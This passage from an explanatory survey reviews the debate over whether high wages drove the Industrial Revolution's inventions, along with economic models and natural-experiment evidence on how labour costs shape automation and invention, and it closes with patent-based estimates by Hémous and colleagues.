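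This is a serious problem for Allen's explanation of the timing, which requires the cost of spinning to have risen before the 1760s. Writing before the new data were available, he replied that the records from before 1730 are too few to show any trend. For wool, the best-documented fibre, there are only 60 observations from 1570 to 1730, compared with 749 for the 1730s alone. His comparison with France is harder to judge because it relies on one traveller, Arthur Young, for pay in both countries. Humphries and Schneider asked for records of actual payments to French spinners.

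Humphries had earlier proposed that the causation ran the other way, and that inventors designed factories to use low-paid women and children. Allen accepts this for the power loom, which let employers replace well-paid male weavers with women. The explanation doesn't fit the jenny, because women had also done the spinning by hand, and the mule later replaced these women with men. Even the loom was worth buying because the workers it replaced earned high wages.

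Historians have also questioned Allen's figures for men. Judy Stephenson found that London building workers might have earned up to 30 per cent less than the usual series shows, because the series records what contractors charged their clients. Allen put the correction at 8 per cent for craftsmen and 17 per cent for labourers, and thought piecework earnings would offset it. Vincent Geloso argued that the Strasbourg wages Allen used for France were too low for much of the 18th century. Allen answered that higher French wages would change the ratio of wages to capital costs only slightly, because they would also raise the cost of building machines.

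### Inventors and skills

Other critics emphasise the supply of inventors. The historian Joel Mokyr argued that Allen's model fits only a few industries, and cited a count in which inventors gave saving labour as their aim in 4.2 per cent of British patents from 1660 to 1800. Mokyr and his colleagues Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda added that many inventions were new or better products, which wages cannot easily explain. The patent count probably understates labour-saving inventions, since inventors who had seen what happened to Hargreaves had good reason not to say that their machines would replace workers. Allen answers the criticism that his model fits few industries by arguing that textiles, mining and iron accounted for most of the growth in productivity.

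Allen himself gives skills and science a large role. Wages were also high in the late Middle Ages, but there was no industrial revolution then. He explains the difference partly by education. The share of English adults who could sign their names rose from 6 per cent in 1500 to 53 per cent in 1800. The steam engine also depended on 17th-century discoveries about the weight of the atmosphere. Arkwright hired clockmakers for five years to design the gearing of his water frame, and Britain had the world's largest watchmaking industry. Allen attributes that industry to high wages as well, because they allowed more people to buy watches. If so, expensive labour increased both the demand for machines and the supply of people who could build them, which makes the two effects very difficult to measure separately.

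### Wages and technology from 1700 to 1914

Otojanov and Fouquet tested Allen's thesis on the whole British economy in *Factor prices and induced technical change in the Industrial Revolution*. They modelled output as made from energy and a combination of labour and capital, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.185 between energy and that combination. A 1 per cent change in their relative price therefore changed the proportions in which firms used them by only about 0.2 per cent. They used this estimate to calculate how fast labour-saving and energy-saving technology must have advanced to account for the data.

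| | 1700–1770 | 1770–1840 | 1840–1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wages, growth per year | 0.13% | 0.20% | 1.02% |
| Labour-saving technology, growth per year | 0.32% | 0.71% | 0.92% |
| Correlation of the two | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Real energy price, growth per year | −0.32% | −0.78% | 0.19% |
| Energy-saving technology, growth per year | −0.53% | −0.48% | −0.39% |

Otojanov and Fouquet concluded that technology had responded to prices as Allen claimed, most strongly after 1840. The timing fits his account of the famous inventions less well, because labour-saving technology sped up most between 1770 and 1840, when wage growth barely changed. The close correlation between wages and technology came later, and it could also be partly due to technology raising wages, since workers who produce more tend to earn more. Otojanov and Fouquet themselves describe a loop in which each raised the other.

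The model also can't show whether technology favoured machines over workers, because in the equation that combines labour with capital, a technology that makes labour more productive makes capital more useful in the same proportion. It can show whether technology favoured energy over labour and capital together. Oddly, the index of energy-saving technology falls throughout a period in which steam engines came to need over 90 per cent less coal for the same work. Otojanov and Fouquet attribute the fall to a rebound effect, in which cheaper energy services led people to use more energy. They also warn that the capital data before 1760 are speculative and that revisions could change the results considerably.

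The index does not separate new inventions from the spread of existing ones. *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution* (Fouquet, 2022), the journal version, describes the main response to prices as the adoption of labour-saving technology, but presents this as support for induced innovation.

### Did cheap labour delay invention?

There is reasonably good evidence that cheap labour delayed the use of machines. France had access to the jenny within a few years but hardly used it, and on most of Allen's assumptions it would have been a poor investment there. Given the objections of Gragnolati and colleagues, there may have been other causes, but low wages at least made the jenny less attractive to buy.

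It is much less clear that cheap labour in France or India delayed invention itself. Bengal spun about 85 million pounds of cotton a year in the middle of the 18th century, while Britain imported about 3 million. If Bengal's spinners had been as expensive as Lancashire's, the market for a spinning machine would have been nearly thirty times as large. But the British market alone was large enough to repay the development of Hargreaves's spinning jenny. In Allen's central case, a jenny in England saved its owner about 14 shillings a year, after allowing for maintenance and a 15 per cent return on the purchase price. At that rate, some 730 jennies would have saved enough in one year to cover the £500 cost of development, and Britain soon had more than 20,000. Cheap labour abroad could have mattered more for a costlier project, such as John Wyatt and Lewis Paul's attempt to develop roller spinning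 in the 1740s, which reportedly cost £50,000 to £60,000 and failed.

Allen makes the stronger claim that without at least one country with Britain's prices, nobody would have taken the first step and the mule would never have followed. We cannot test this, because there is no comparable world in which every country had cheap labour. His estimates also do not explain why the jenny was invented when it was. He calculates that it would have been profitable in England from about 1700, but Hargreaves did not build one until more than sixty years later.

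## Economic models of when scarce labour speeds up invention, 1998 to 2022

Allen compared the price of each machine with a wage that he took as given. But when many firms buy machines, wages change too, which affects whether the next machine is worth buying. The economist Joseph Zeira included both effects in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), which models inventions that let firms make a product with less labour but more capital. In the model, firms adopt these inventions only in highly productive countries, which widens the productivity gap between those countries and the rest.

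### When adoption raises wages

*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) presents the version of the mechanism that is easiest to follow. In its task model, workers can do any task, but machines can do only the tasks for which someone has invented a machine. The country can borrow as much capital as it wants at a fixed interest rate.

Suppose a country's output depends on ten tasks:

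output = *A* × (√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + … + √*x*₁₀)²

Here each *x* is the amount of one task that gets done, and *A* is the country's general productivity. An hour of work completes one unit of any task. Competition brings the price of each task down to its cost, which is the wage if people do it and the machine's cost, including interest, if a machine does. The ten prices then satisfy

1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*p*₁₀ = 1/*A*

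Now suppose inventors offer a machine that does one of the tasks for $5 a unit and another that does a different task for $11 a unit. The table compares two countries that can buy both machines at these prices.

| | Productive country (*A* = 1) | Less productive country (*A* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage with no machines | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Wage once the $5 machine is on sale | $11.25 | $4.00 |
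| Wage once the $11 machine is also on sale | $11.28 | $4.00 |
| Final output per hour of work, before the cost of machines | $15.91 | $4.00 |

At a wage of $10, the $11 machine would lose money. But the $5 machine makes one task cheaper, so firms expand and need more of the other nine tasks done. This raises the wage to $11.25, so the $11 machine becomes worth buying. In the less productive country the wage is $4, so firms buy neither machine. The more productive country starts with 2.5 times as much output per hour as the other and ends with about four times as much.

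Labour is expensive in this example because it is productive, not because it is scarce. If half the workers left, investors would withdraw half the capital and the wage would stay the same. The feedback is also weak when a machine costs almost as much as the workers it replaces, so the $11 machine raises the wage by only three cents.

Nakamura and Zeira point out two ways in which the 1998 model does not fit the facts. In that model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as machines take over more tasks, and growth never exceeds what additional labour and capital can explain, although economists consistently measure growth that does. Nakamura and Zeira address both problems by assuming that new tasks for workers keep appearing. In the example, two new tasks that only people can do would raise the wage from $11.28 to $14.10, making a $13 machine worth buying. New tasks thus keep wages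 high enough for automation to continue. If they appear too slowly, wages stop rising and firms leave the latest machines unused.

Zeira's 1998 model is about adoption, but he moved on to invention in a later paper, *Machines as Engines of Growth*. There he argued that inventors raise productivity by creating machines that do jobs workers used to do. High wages encourage the use of machines, and industrialisation in turn raises wages.

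### Acemoglu's theorem

Acemoglu asked more generally when a shortage of workers leads to better technology. In his main model, *L* is the number of workers and θ is the level of technology. *G*(*L*, θ) is what an inventor earns by selling technology θ in an economy with *L* workers, and *C*(θ) is the cost of developing it. The inventor's earnings are proportional to total output, and the amounts of capital and land are fixed. The inventor chooses θ to maximise

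*G*(*L*, θ) − *C*(θ)

and therefore keeps improving the technology until the next improvement would cost as much as it earns.

Acemoglu calls technology strongly labour-saving if improving it lowers the output added by one more worker, and strongly labour-complementary if improving it raises that amount. He proved that scarce labour encourages better technology if technology is strongly labour-saving and discourages it if technology is strongly labour-complementary. When a single number can describe the level of technology, the response to a change in the workforce is

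dθ/d*L* = (∂²*G*/∂*L*∂θ) / (*C*″(θ) − ∂²*G*/∂θ²)

The denominator is positive under Acemoglu's assumptions, so the direction of the effect depends on the sign of the numerator. The numerator measures how better technology changes the output added by one more worker. Because the order of differentiation does not matter, it also measures how one more worker changes the value of better technology. So if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, losing workers makes better technology more valuable.

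The table works through one example of each kind.

| | Strongly labour-saving | Strongly labour-complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Output minus the cost of technology | 2√(*L* + θ) − 0.1θ | 2√(θ*L*) − θ |
| Output added by one more worker | 1/√(*L* + θ) | √(θ/*L*) |
| Best level of technology | θ = 100 − *L* | θ = *L* |
| Best θ with 80 workers | 20 | 80 |
| Best θ with 60 workers | 40 | 60 |

In the labour-saving example, a unit of technology does the same job as a worker. Adding technology is worthwhile until workers and units of technology total 100, so when 20 workers leave, 20 units replace them. In the complementary example, technology is useless without workers, so when 20 workers leave, 20 units of technology are no longer worth their cost.

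A minimum wage or a payroll tax can also make labour expensive without any change in the population. Acemoglu shows that imposing a wage above the market level has the same effect as scarcity, provided that higher wages still go with lower employment after technology has adjusted. That condition fails if a larger workforce attracts enough technology that complements labour for wages to rise as the number of workers grows. High wages would then be a sign of plentiful labour, and researchers would learn little about the effect of scarcity by comparing high-wage and low-wage countries.

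### Whether the new technology is an advance

A change in technology is not always an improvement. If competitive firms choose θ themselves in the labour-saving example, they choose 20 when there are 80 workers, and output minus the cost of technology is 18. If they switched to 40, the level they would choose with 60 workers, it would fall to 17.9. Acemoglu applies this reasoning to Habakkuk's comparison. If British firms were free to use American methods and chose not to, those methods would have reduced Britain's net output. American firms may have had good reason to use more machinery, but that alone did not make their technology more advanced.

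The result is different when an inventor sells to many firms, because the inventor receives only part of the benefit. In Acemoglu's model, the economy gains more than twice what the inventor earns, before subtracting the cost of development. Suppose it gains three times as much. Net output in the labour-saving example is then

6√(*L* + θ) − 0.1θ

The inventor still chooses a θ of 20 when there are 80 workers, which gives a net output of 58. A θ of 40 would give 61.7, but the inventor would earn less. The economy therefore has too little technology to begin with, and anything that leads the inventor to develop more, including scarce labour, helps correct the shortfall.

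Spillovers between firms also lead each firm to choose less technology than would be best for the economy, even without a monopolist. If one firm's experience with a machine teaches other firms how to use it, the first firm pays for knowledge that benefits them all.

Better technology may make up for only part of the output lost when the workforce shrinks. When the workforce falls from 80 to 60 and the inventor responds by raising the level of technology, θ, from 20 to 40, net output falls from 58 to 56. It would have fallen to 51.7 if θ had stayed at 20, so the additional invention makes up about two-thirds of the loss. In another of Acemoglu's examples, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and cuts employment by almost half. The inventor responds by moving production further from labour to capital, raising a measure of this shift from 0.75 to 0.8. Total net output can then rise despite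 the lost jobs.

### Why standard growth models predict the opposite

Most models of economic growth assume that better technology makes workers more productive. In the simplest models, technology multiplies total output. With a 10 per cent improvement, a worker who used to add $100 of output adds $110, so the technology is strongly labour-complementary and scarce labour discourages it. This always holds for the Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard textbook formula, as long as technology does not change its exponents.

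Scarce labour also slows progress in models where new technology comes built into equipment. With fewer people to operate it, equipment earns a lower return, so firms buy less of it and the technology spreads more slowly. In models based on the cost of ideas, a smaller workforce shrinks the market over which firms can spread the cost of research. In early models of this kind, such as Romer's, a smaller workforce permanently reduces the growth rate. In later ones, such as Charles Jones's, it reduces the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

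Wages have risen enormously along with technology, which seems to support these models. Acemoglu acknowledges that this makes strongly labour-complementary technology look more plausible, but he also shows that wages can rise over the long run even if each advance initially reduces them. In his example, replacing workers with machines adds to the knowledge on which later producers build. If a wave of automation cut wages by 5 per cent but raised their annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent, wages would overtake their old path after ten or eleven years.

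The long rise in wages therefore does not show which kind of technology is more common. Acemoglu treats this as an open empirical question. He suggests that British and American technology in the late 18th and 19th centuries may have been strongly labour-saving, while technology in today's industrial economies may not be. The answer may also differ between industries. When labour becomes scarce, wages rise everywhere and every industry employs fewer people, but technology can advance in one industry and fall back in another.

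### Machines that take over tasks

Acemoglu found that technology tends to be strongly labour-saving when machines take over whole tasks, as in Zeira's model. Automating a task moves its workers into the remaining tasks, where each extra person adds less. But automation also raises total output, which makes the remaining work more valuable. If this effect is large enough, the technology is not strongly labour-saving. In one version of the model, with a fixed input such as land and diminishing returns to labour and capital together, the loss of tasks always outweighs the gain in output.

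Automation raised wages in the ten-task example because capital flowed in from abroad at a fixed interest rate. If the amount of capital is fixed, automating another task spreads the same capital over more tasks. Output then rises less, and the workers who lose that task can pull wages down. Whether automation raises or lowers wages therefore depends partly on how quickly investors supply more capital.

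Capital can in turn affect what people invent. Economists usually expect more capital to raise wages, because it gives each worker more equipment. Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, notes that this result depends on technology not changing as capital accumulates. If abundant capital leads inventors to develop machines that replace people, wages may not rise.

### From little automation to a steady rate

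Hémous and Olsen, in *The Rise of the Machines* (2022), modelled how the incentive to automate changes as an economy grows richer. In their model, firms make many different products using low-skilled and high-skilled workers. High-skilled workers can also do research, either to create new products or to automate existing ones. Automation lets a firm replace some low-skilled workers with machines. People always make new products by hand at first, because new tasks tend to involve unforeseen problems that machines cannot yet handle.

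The profit of a non-automated firm divided by that of an automated firm is

(1 + φ*w*^(ε−1))^(−μ)

Here *w* is the low-skilled wage, φ reflects how productive machines are and ε measures how easily they replace low-skilled workers. The exponent μ depends on ε, on low-skilled labour's share of costs and on how readily customers switch between products. The table shows how much more an automated firm earns if φ is 0.1, ε is 3 and μ is 0.5.

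| Low-skilled wage | Profit ratio, non-automated to automated | Extra profit of an automated firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 232% |

The price of a machine is the same in every row. Higher wages help the automated firm because it avoids part of the cost increase and takes customers from firms that cannot avoid it.

Research also becomes more expensive as the economy grows, because it depends on high-skilled workers whose wages rise too. In the model, the cost of automation research grows in line with the average profit per product. The incentive to automate therefore depends roughly on the extra profit from automation divided by average profit:

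(1 − *r*) / (*G* + (1 − *G*)*r*)

where *r* is the profit ratio in the table and *G* is the share of products that firms have already automated.

At first, low-skilled wages are low, so the incentive to automate is close to zero. Almost all research goes into new products, and the wages of both groups rise at about the same rate. As wages rise, automation becomes more profitable and attracts more of the researchers. *G* increases, high-skilled wages pull further ahead of low-skilled wages, and labour's share of income falls. For some parameter values, low-skilled wages fall for a time.

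The incentive to automate eventually stops growing. If firms have already automated 90 per cent of products, automating another can add at most about 1.1 times the average profit, however high wages go. New products that people make by hand also keep appearing, so the share of automated products settles below 100 per cent. Low-skilled wages keep rising, but more slowly than output, and half as fast with the values used in the table.

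Low wages in this model delay the invention of labour-replacing machines. An economy that starts with few enough products, and therefore low enough wages, can go any given length of time with almost no automation. But as long as research is productive enough, wages keep rising and automation eventually takes off. The model has only one economy, so its early phase describes a world in which labour is cheap everywhere. Allen was discussing the same situation when he claimed that nobody would have taken the first step without at least one country with Britain's prices. The model shows how such a delay could happen, but not how long it would have lasted in the 18th century.

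### How well the model fits the United States

Hémous and Olsen fitted an extended version of their model to American data from 1963 to 2012. Over that period, the pay of college-educated workers rose by 33 per cent relative to that of other workers. In the fitted model, the share of products that are automated rises from 2.5 per cent in 1963 to 20 per cent in 1986 and 64 per cent in 2012, and eventually approaches 92 per cent. Labour's share of income falls by 8.7 percentage points in the model, compared with 6.6 points in the data.

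They then fitted a model in which the share of automated products stays constant, and it could not reproduce the changes in relative pay and the labour share. This supports their claim that automation increased, but it does not show that wages caused the increase. Letting technology follow whatever path best fitted the data gave only slightly better results than the model in which wages drive automation. However, that model has 13 adjustable parameters and two adjustable starting values, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a simpler model. It is stronger evidence that the model still predicted the later years well when they used only the first 30 years to set the parameters. Patent records also suggest that automation made up a growing share of inventions.

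The model offers an explanation for why growth did not speed up as automation increased. Researchers who work on automation cannot also create new products, so additional automation partly displaces other progress. If the total number of researchers is fixed and higher wages move some of them from creating products to automation, labour-replacing machines can arrive sooner even though invention as a whole does not speed up.

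In the extended version, machines and high-skilled workers together replace low-skilled workers, and the fitted model gives high-skilled labour a weight of 73 per cent in that combination. The incentive to automate therefore depends on low-skilled wages relative to both high-skilled wages and the cost of capital. If all wages rose by 10 per cent and the cost of capital stayed the same, low-skilled wages would rise by only about 2.6 per cent relative to the cost of replacing low-skilled workers. If only low-skilled wages rose, the relative increase would be the full 10 per cent. A general rise in wages may therefore have little effect on automation when machines need skilled staff to design, install or supervise them.

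### When automation slows itself down

In Zeira's model, each round of automation raises wages and so encourages the next. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) describes the opposite feedback. In its model, inventors can either automate existing tasks or create new tasks for people. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less profitable and creating new tasks more profitable.

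Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine can do the same work for $16. The machine saves $4 for every hour of labour it replaces. If automation lowers the wage to $18, the next machine that costs $16 saves only $2, so its inventor can charge half as much. The lower wage also makes new products that need human workers cheaper to make. Some inventors therefore switch from automation to creating new tasks for workers, which increases the demand for labour and supports wages.

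Falling wages discourage automation much less if machines are very cheap. If a machine costs $2, a fall in wages from $20 to $18 reduces the saving from $18 to $16, so its inventor still has almost as much to gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms end up automating every task. Otherwise, the economy settles into steady growth, with automation and new tasks advancing together.

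The balance also depends on what the new tasks are like. Hémous and Olsen point out that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers are more productive in new tasks than in old ones. In Hémous and Olsen's own model, workers have no such advantage in new tasks, and low-skilled wages keep falling further behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that old tasks disappear as new ones arrive, whereas in Nakamura and Zeira's model the old tasks remain. None of these models explains why inventors would keep finding tasks that people do better than machines. If AI could learn a new task as quickly as a person, creating tasks would no longer support wages in this way.

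### Which case AI fits

AI that takes over whole tasks resembles strongly labour-saving technology. Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer enquiries a day and a clerk can answer 50, so it needs 20 clerks. If an AI system answers 600 of them without help, the company needs only eight clerks, and a ninth would add nothing. A company that could hire all 20 clerks would only save wages by using the system, but one that could hire only ten would answer 500 more enquiries a day. A shortage of clerks can therefore make the system more valuable.

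AI that assists people is harder to classify. A tool that saves each worker a tenth of their time is worth roughly a tenth of what employers spend on labour, so its value depends on the number of workers as well as the wage. For technology that multiplies what each worker can do, Acemoglu's condition amounts to whether the total wage bill rises or falls when labour becomes scarce.

| | Workers | Hourly labour cost | Total wage bill per hour | Value of saving a tenth of the time |
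|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Wages rise a little | 90 | $21 | $1,890 | $189 |
| Wages rise a lot | 90 | $25 | $2,250 | $225 |

In the second row, the loss of workers matters more than the higher wage, so scarcity discourages the tool. In the third row, scarcity encourages it, even though the tool helps workers rather than replacing them. Wages are likely to rise a lot if firms cannot easily replace the missing workers with other inputs. In Acemoglu's version with constant returns to labour and capital, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between them (how readily firms switch from one to the other when prices change). If labour earns 60 per cent of their combined income, a labour shortage increases the incentive to improve the tool when the elasticity is below 0.4 and reduces it when the elasticity is above 0.4.

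The same general-purpose model can answer enquiries on its own for one customer and help a clerk answer them for another. Its developer invests based on revenue from both uses. Suppose it earns $40 million from replacing workers and $60 million from assisting them. If a labour shortage raised the first amount by 10 per cent and cut the second by 5 per cent, total revenue would rise by $1 million. If the amounts were instead $20 million and $80 million, the same percentage changes would reduce total revenue by $2 million. Acemoglu's theorem yields no general result when scarcity affects different parts of a technology in opposite directions.

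In Hémous and Olsen's model, machines replace only low-skilled workers and high-skilled workers do the research, so a rise in high-skilled wages makes automation more expensive to invent. Hémous and Olsen note that AI may also automate high-skilled tasks. If AI could replace high-skilled workers, the same rise in wages would also increase the savings from using it. High wages for programmers, for example, make an AI system that writes software more valuable, but they also make it more expensive to develop until the system can do part of the programming itself.

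## What natural experiments show about wages and automation, 2011 to 2025

In Acemoglu's theory, costly labour speeds up invention for some technologies and slows it down for others, so only data can show which effect is larger in practice. Simply comparing the number of machines in high-wage and low-wage places can overstate or understate the effect of wages on automation. A town may have high wages because its machines make workers more productive, or it may have both high wages and many machines because it has good schools or cheap credit. Machines that replace low-skilled workers can also push wages down in heavily automated towns. Lewis (2012), in *Immigration and Production Technology*, warned that much of the evidence that technology adapts to the workforce consisted of correlations across countries or over time, which may be spurious.

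Economists have tried to avoid the problem with natural experiments, events that change the supply or cost of labour in some places but not others for reasons unrelated to machines. They compare how the use of machines changed in the affected and unaffected places. If farms in the affected counties go from 100 machines to 180, while similar farms elsewhere go from 100 to 130, economists attribute 50 of the 80 extra machines to the event. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers cannot check that directly, but they can check whether the groups were changing in the same way beforehand.

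### Immigration and factory automation

In the 1980s and 1990s, immigration increased the number of workers without a high-school diploma much faster in some American cities than in others. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) uses this difference to study factories' adoption of automation equipment. It combines census data on workers with government surveys from 1988 and 1993 that recorded which equipment factories used.

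Immigrants may choose cities where factories are hiring, so Lewis could not treat their arrival as unrelated to what the factories were doing. Economists usually deal with this by predicting each city's inflow from where earlier immigrants settled. If 10 per cent of earlier arrivals from a country live in Detroit, they assign Detroit 10 per cent of later arrivals from that country, whatever is happening in the city's factories at the time. The prediction works because new immigrants tend to settle near family and people from the same culture.

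Factories in cities where less-skilled labour became more plentiful added significantly less machinery per unit of output than factories elsewhere, although the two groups initially had similar plans to automate. The difference also appeared within narrowly defined industries, so it did not arise just because these cities specialised in goods that need few machines. Lewis estimates that a 10 per cent rise in the number of high-school dropouts per graduate reduces equipment per unit of output by about 1.6 per cent.

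That figure covers all equipment, and automation equipment seems to respond more strongly. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, combined Lewis's results on automation with his results on wages and calculated that the elasticity of automation with respect to low-skilled wages, relative to high-skilled wages, was 3.6. This required several assumptions, and they advise treating the number with caution.

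When less-skilled immigrants arrive, factories buy fewer machines and hire more people, which supports the wages of less-skilled workers. Lewis calculated that a change in the mix of skills alters relative wages by about 40 per cent less when firms can adjust their equipment in this way.

The machines in Lewis's study replaced the least-skilled workers and were more useful to factories with mid-skilled ones, but this is not true of all machinery. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) used immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930 in a similar way. They found that before about 1890, capital complemented low-skilled labour more than high-skilled labour, the opposite of the modern pattern. An inflow of low-skilled workers could therefore have encouraged investment in machinery in 1870 and discouraged it in 1990.

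### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) studies what happened to farming after many Black workers left the flooded area. White planters had depended on these workers and had kept their pay low, partly through restrictive laws and the threat of violence. After the flood, planters controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards beat people who tried to leave and forced others to work. Many families went north when they could.

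Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded and unflooded counties within the same states, using 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. The Black share of the population fell by about 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones between 1920 and 1930, and the decline lasted for decades.

Farm machinery took longer to change. In 1930, flooded counties had no more of it relative to unflooded counties than before the flood. By 1940, their farm equipment was worth 46 to 81 per cent more than if it had followed the trend in unflooded counties, depending on which geographic differences the calculation adjusts for. By 1970, it was worth between two and three times as much as if it had followed that trend. Tractors spread faster in flooded counties, but they were still so rare in 1940 that the difference was about one extra tractor for every 25 farms.

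The need to replace equipment destroyed by the flood does not seem to explain why farmers bought more modern machines. If it did, spending should have jumped immediately, and the gap between flooded counties and others should then have closed as farmers elsewhere replaced their own equipment. The gap widened instead, and farmers in flooded counties began by restoring their stock of mules and horses, the older source of power. Living near a river does not seem to explain the result either. Hornbeck and Naidu looked at 243 counties in other southern states and found that those close to major rivers changed in much the same way after 1927 as those further away. They had no county data on wages, so they could show that the loss of workers led to mechanisation but not how much wages had to rise first.

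The planters do not seem to have gained from the change. Land values should have jumped after the flood if buyers had expected mechanised farming to be more profitable, but they did not. Planters also tried hard to keep their workers. This fits Acemoglu's argument that firms can respond to scarce labour by using more machinery without becoming better off.

Hornbeck and Naidu thought the flood was probably too small to encourage invention. The affected farmers were a small part of the market for farm machinery, and the tractors they bought had been available before 1927. When the mechanical cotton picker spread in the 1950s and 1960s, average farm size grew particularly fast in the flooded counties. The loss of workers in 1927 had thus made these counties more likely to use machines introduced decades later.

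### Farm workers from Mexico and minimum wages in China

Until the end of 1964, the bracero programme brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts. The government ended it to improve wages and employment for farm workers already in the United States. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had not. Almost half a million workers lost access to these jobs, but Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on farm wages or employment. They could reject the wage increase that theory predicts when technology stays the same. Farmers had adopted methods that needed less labour and switched crops.

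A machine that is already on sale can limit how much wages rise. Suppose farmers pay $1 an hour and could buy a harvester with a break-even wage of $1.10. When workers become scarce, farmers raise pay to compete for them, but once the wage reaches $1.10 they buy harvesters instead. The wage rises by only 10 cents, even if half the workers have gone. Someone who looked only at wages would miss the large increase in automation that the labour shortage caused.

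Minimum wages are a more direct test because the law itself raises the cost of labour. Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang found in 2021 that minimum wage increases led Chinese firms to adopt industrial robots, according to Hémous and colleagues. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found in 2018 that minimum wage increases displaced workers in jobs that machines could do. Most of the other evidence comes from rich countries, but the Chinese result suggests that firms in a country known for cheap labour also automate when labour becomes more expensive.

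Together, these studies are strong evidence that labour costs affect adoption. They cover farms and factories over most of a century, and the changes in labour supply had very different causes. But the studies mostly concern machines that already existed.

### Measuring an inventor's exposure to wages

Testing whether wages affect invention is harder, because an inventor's customers may be in many countries. Hémous and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in 2025, were the first to estimate how individual firms' automation inventions respond to the wages their customers pay.

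Patent offices sort inventions into detailed technology categories, but none of these is simply "automation", so Hémous and colleagues had to identify the automation patents themselves. They searched about 268,000 European machinery patent applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". If more than 48 per cent of the patents in a category contained at least one of the terms, they counted the whole category as automation. Roughly the top 5 per cent of categories met this threshold. The researchers could then classify patents from anywhere in the world, even without the text. Some individual patents will be in the wrong group, but the measure seems to track automation, since US industries whose machinery was more automation-intensive lost more routine work between 1980 and 1998.

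Next, they estimated where each firm sold its machines. A patent protects an invention only in the countries where the firm files it, and filing costs money, so firms tend to file where they expect to sell. Hémous and colleagues calculated what share of a firm's earlier machinery patents covered each country. They then gave larger economies more weight, in proportion to GDP raised to the power 0.35, so that a country with ten times the GDP counts about 2.2 times as much. The average labour cost that firm *i*'s customers face in year *t* is

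*w*(*i*, *t*) = Σ κ(*i*, *c*) × *w*(*c*, *t*), summed over all countries *c*

where *w*(*c*, *t*) is the hourly labour cost in country *c* and κ(*i*, *c*) is the weight of that country for the firm. The weights add up to one. They come from patents filed between 1971 and 1994, before the period of the study, so a firm could not change them by moving into new markets in response to later wages.

Two hypothetical German firms show how the comparison works. Low-skilled labour costs $20 an hour everywhere until the cost in Italy rises to $22.

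| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Germany | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of the United States | 40% | 10% |
| Weight of Italy | 10% | 40% |
| Average labour cost before | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Average labour cost after | $20.20 | $20.80 |
| Increase | 1% | 4% |

If Firm B's automation patenting then rises more than Firm A's, Italian wages are a plausible reason. A change in German taxes or research funding would affect both firms, so it cannot explain the difference.

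### What happened to automation patents

Hémous and colleagues applied this method to 3,236 firms that filed automation patents between 1997 and 2011, using labour costs from 41 countries. These firms accounted for more than half of the world's automation patents in machinery, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries. The median firm filed two over the whole period, while the top 1 per cent of firms filed at least 194 each.

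The table gives the elasticity of patents with respect to the wages customers paid two years earlier. Low-skilled workers have no high-school diploma, and high-skilled workers have a college degree. All estimates adjust for the business cycle and for labour productivity in the customers' countries.

| Comparison | Automation patents: low-skilled wages | Automation patents: high-skilled wages | Other machinery patents: low-skilled wages | Other machinery patents: high-skilled wages |
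|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 2.7 | −2.6 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Firms from the same country | 2.6 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Firms from the same country, foreign wages only | 5.3 | −2.9 | 1.7 | −0.6 |

With an elasticity of 2.7, a 10 per cent rise in low-skilled wages leads to about 30 per cent more automation patents. Higher wages for skilled workers reduce automation patents, probably because factories need skilled people to program, operate and maintain the machines. None of the estimates for other machinery patents in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. A general boom in demand for machinery would have raised both kinds of patent, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

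In the first row of the table, a 10 per cent rise in both groups' wages would leave the number of automation patents almost unchanged, because the two elasticities have opposite signs. Hémous and colleagues estimated nine versions of their main equation, and the sum of the two elasticities ranges from about −0.6 to 2.4. The study therefore provides good evidence that low-skilled wages relative to high-skilled wages affect automation inventions, but much weaker evidence that the general level of wages does. The earlier growth model by Hémous and Olsen had a similar implication, because its machines needed skilled workers.

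The study also bears on whether higher wages speed up invention or only change its direction. If firms had only moved researchers from other machinery to automation, patents for other machinery should have fallen. The estimates show no such fall, but they are too imprecise to rule out one of about 4 per cent. A fall of that size could offset a 30 per cent rise in automation patents at a firm where automation makes up an eighth of machinery patents. Firms could also have taken researchers from projects outside machinery.

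Several checks make the main result less likely to be a coincidence. Hémous and colleagues randomly reassigned wage histories between countries 4,000 times, for example giving Germany Canada's history. In seven of the nine versions, the reassigned histories produced an effect of low-skilled wages as large as the real one less than 3 per cent of the time. Wages several years in the future also did not predict patents, which suggests that firms selling to countries with rising wages were not already on a different patenting trend before wages rose.

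The effect was largest after two years, which is quick for research. Hémous and colleagues suggest that firms may prioritise projects they have already begun. If so, the short-run effect of higher wages is partly to speed up inventions already under way.

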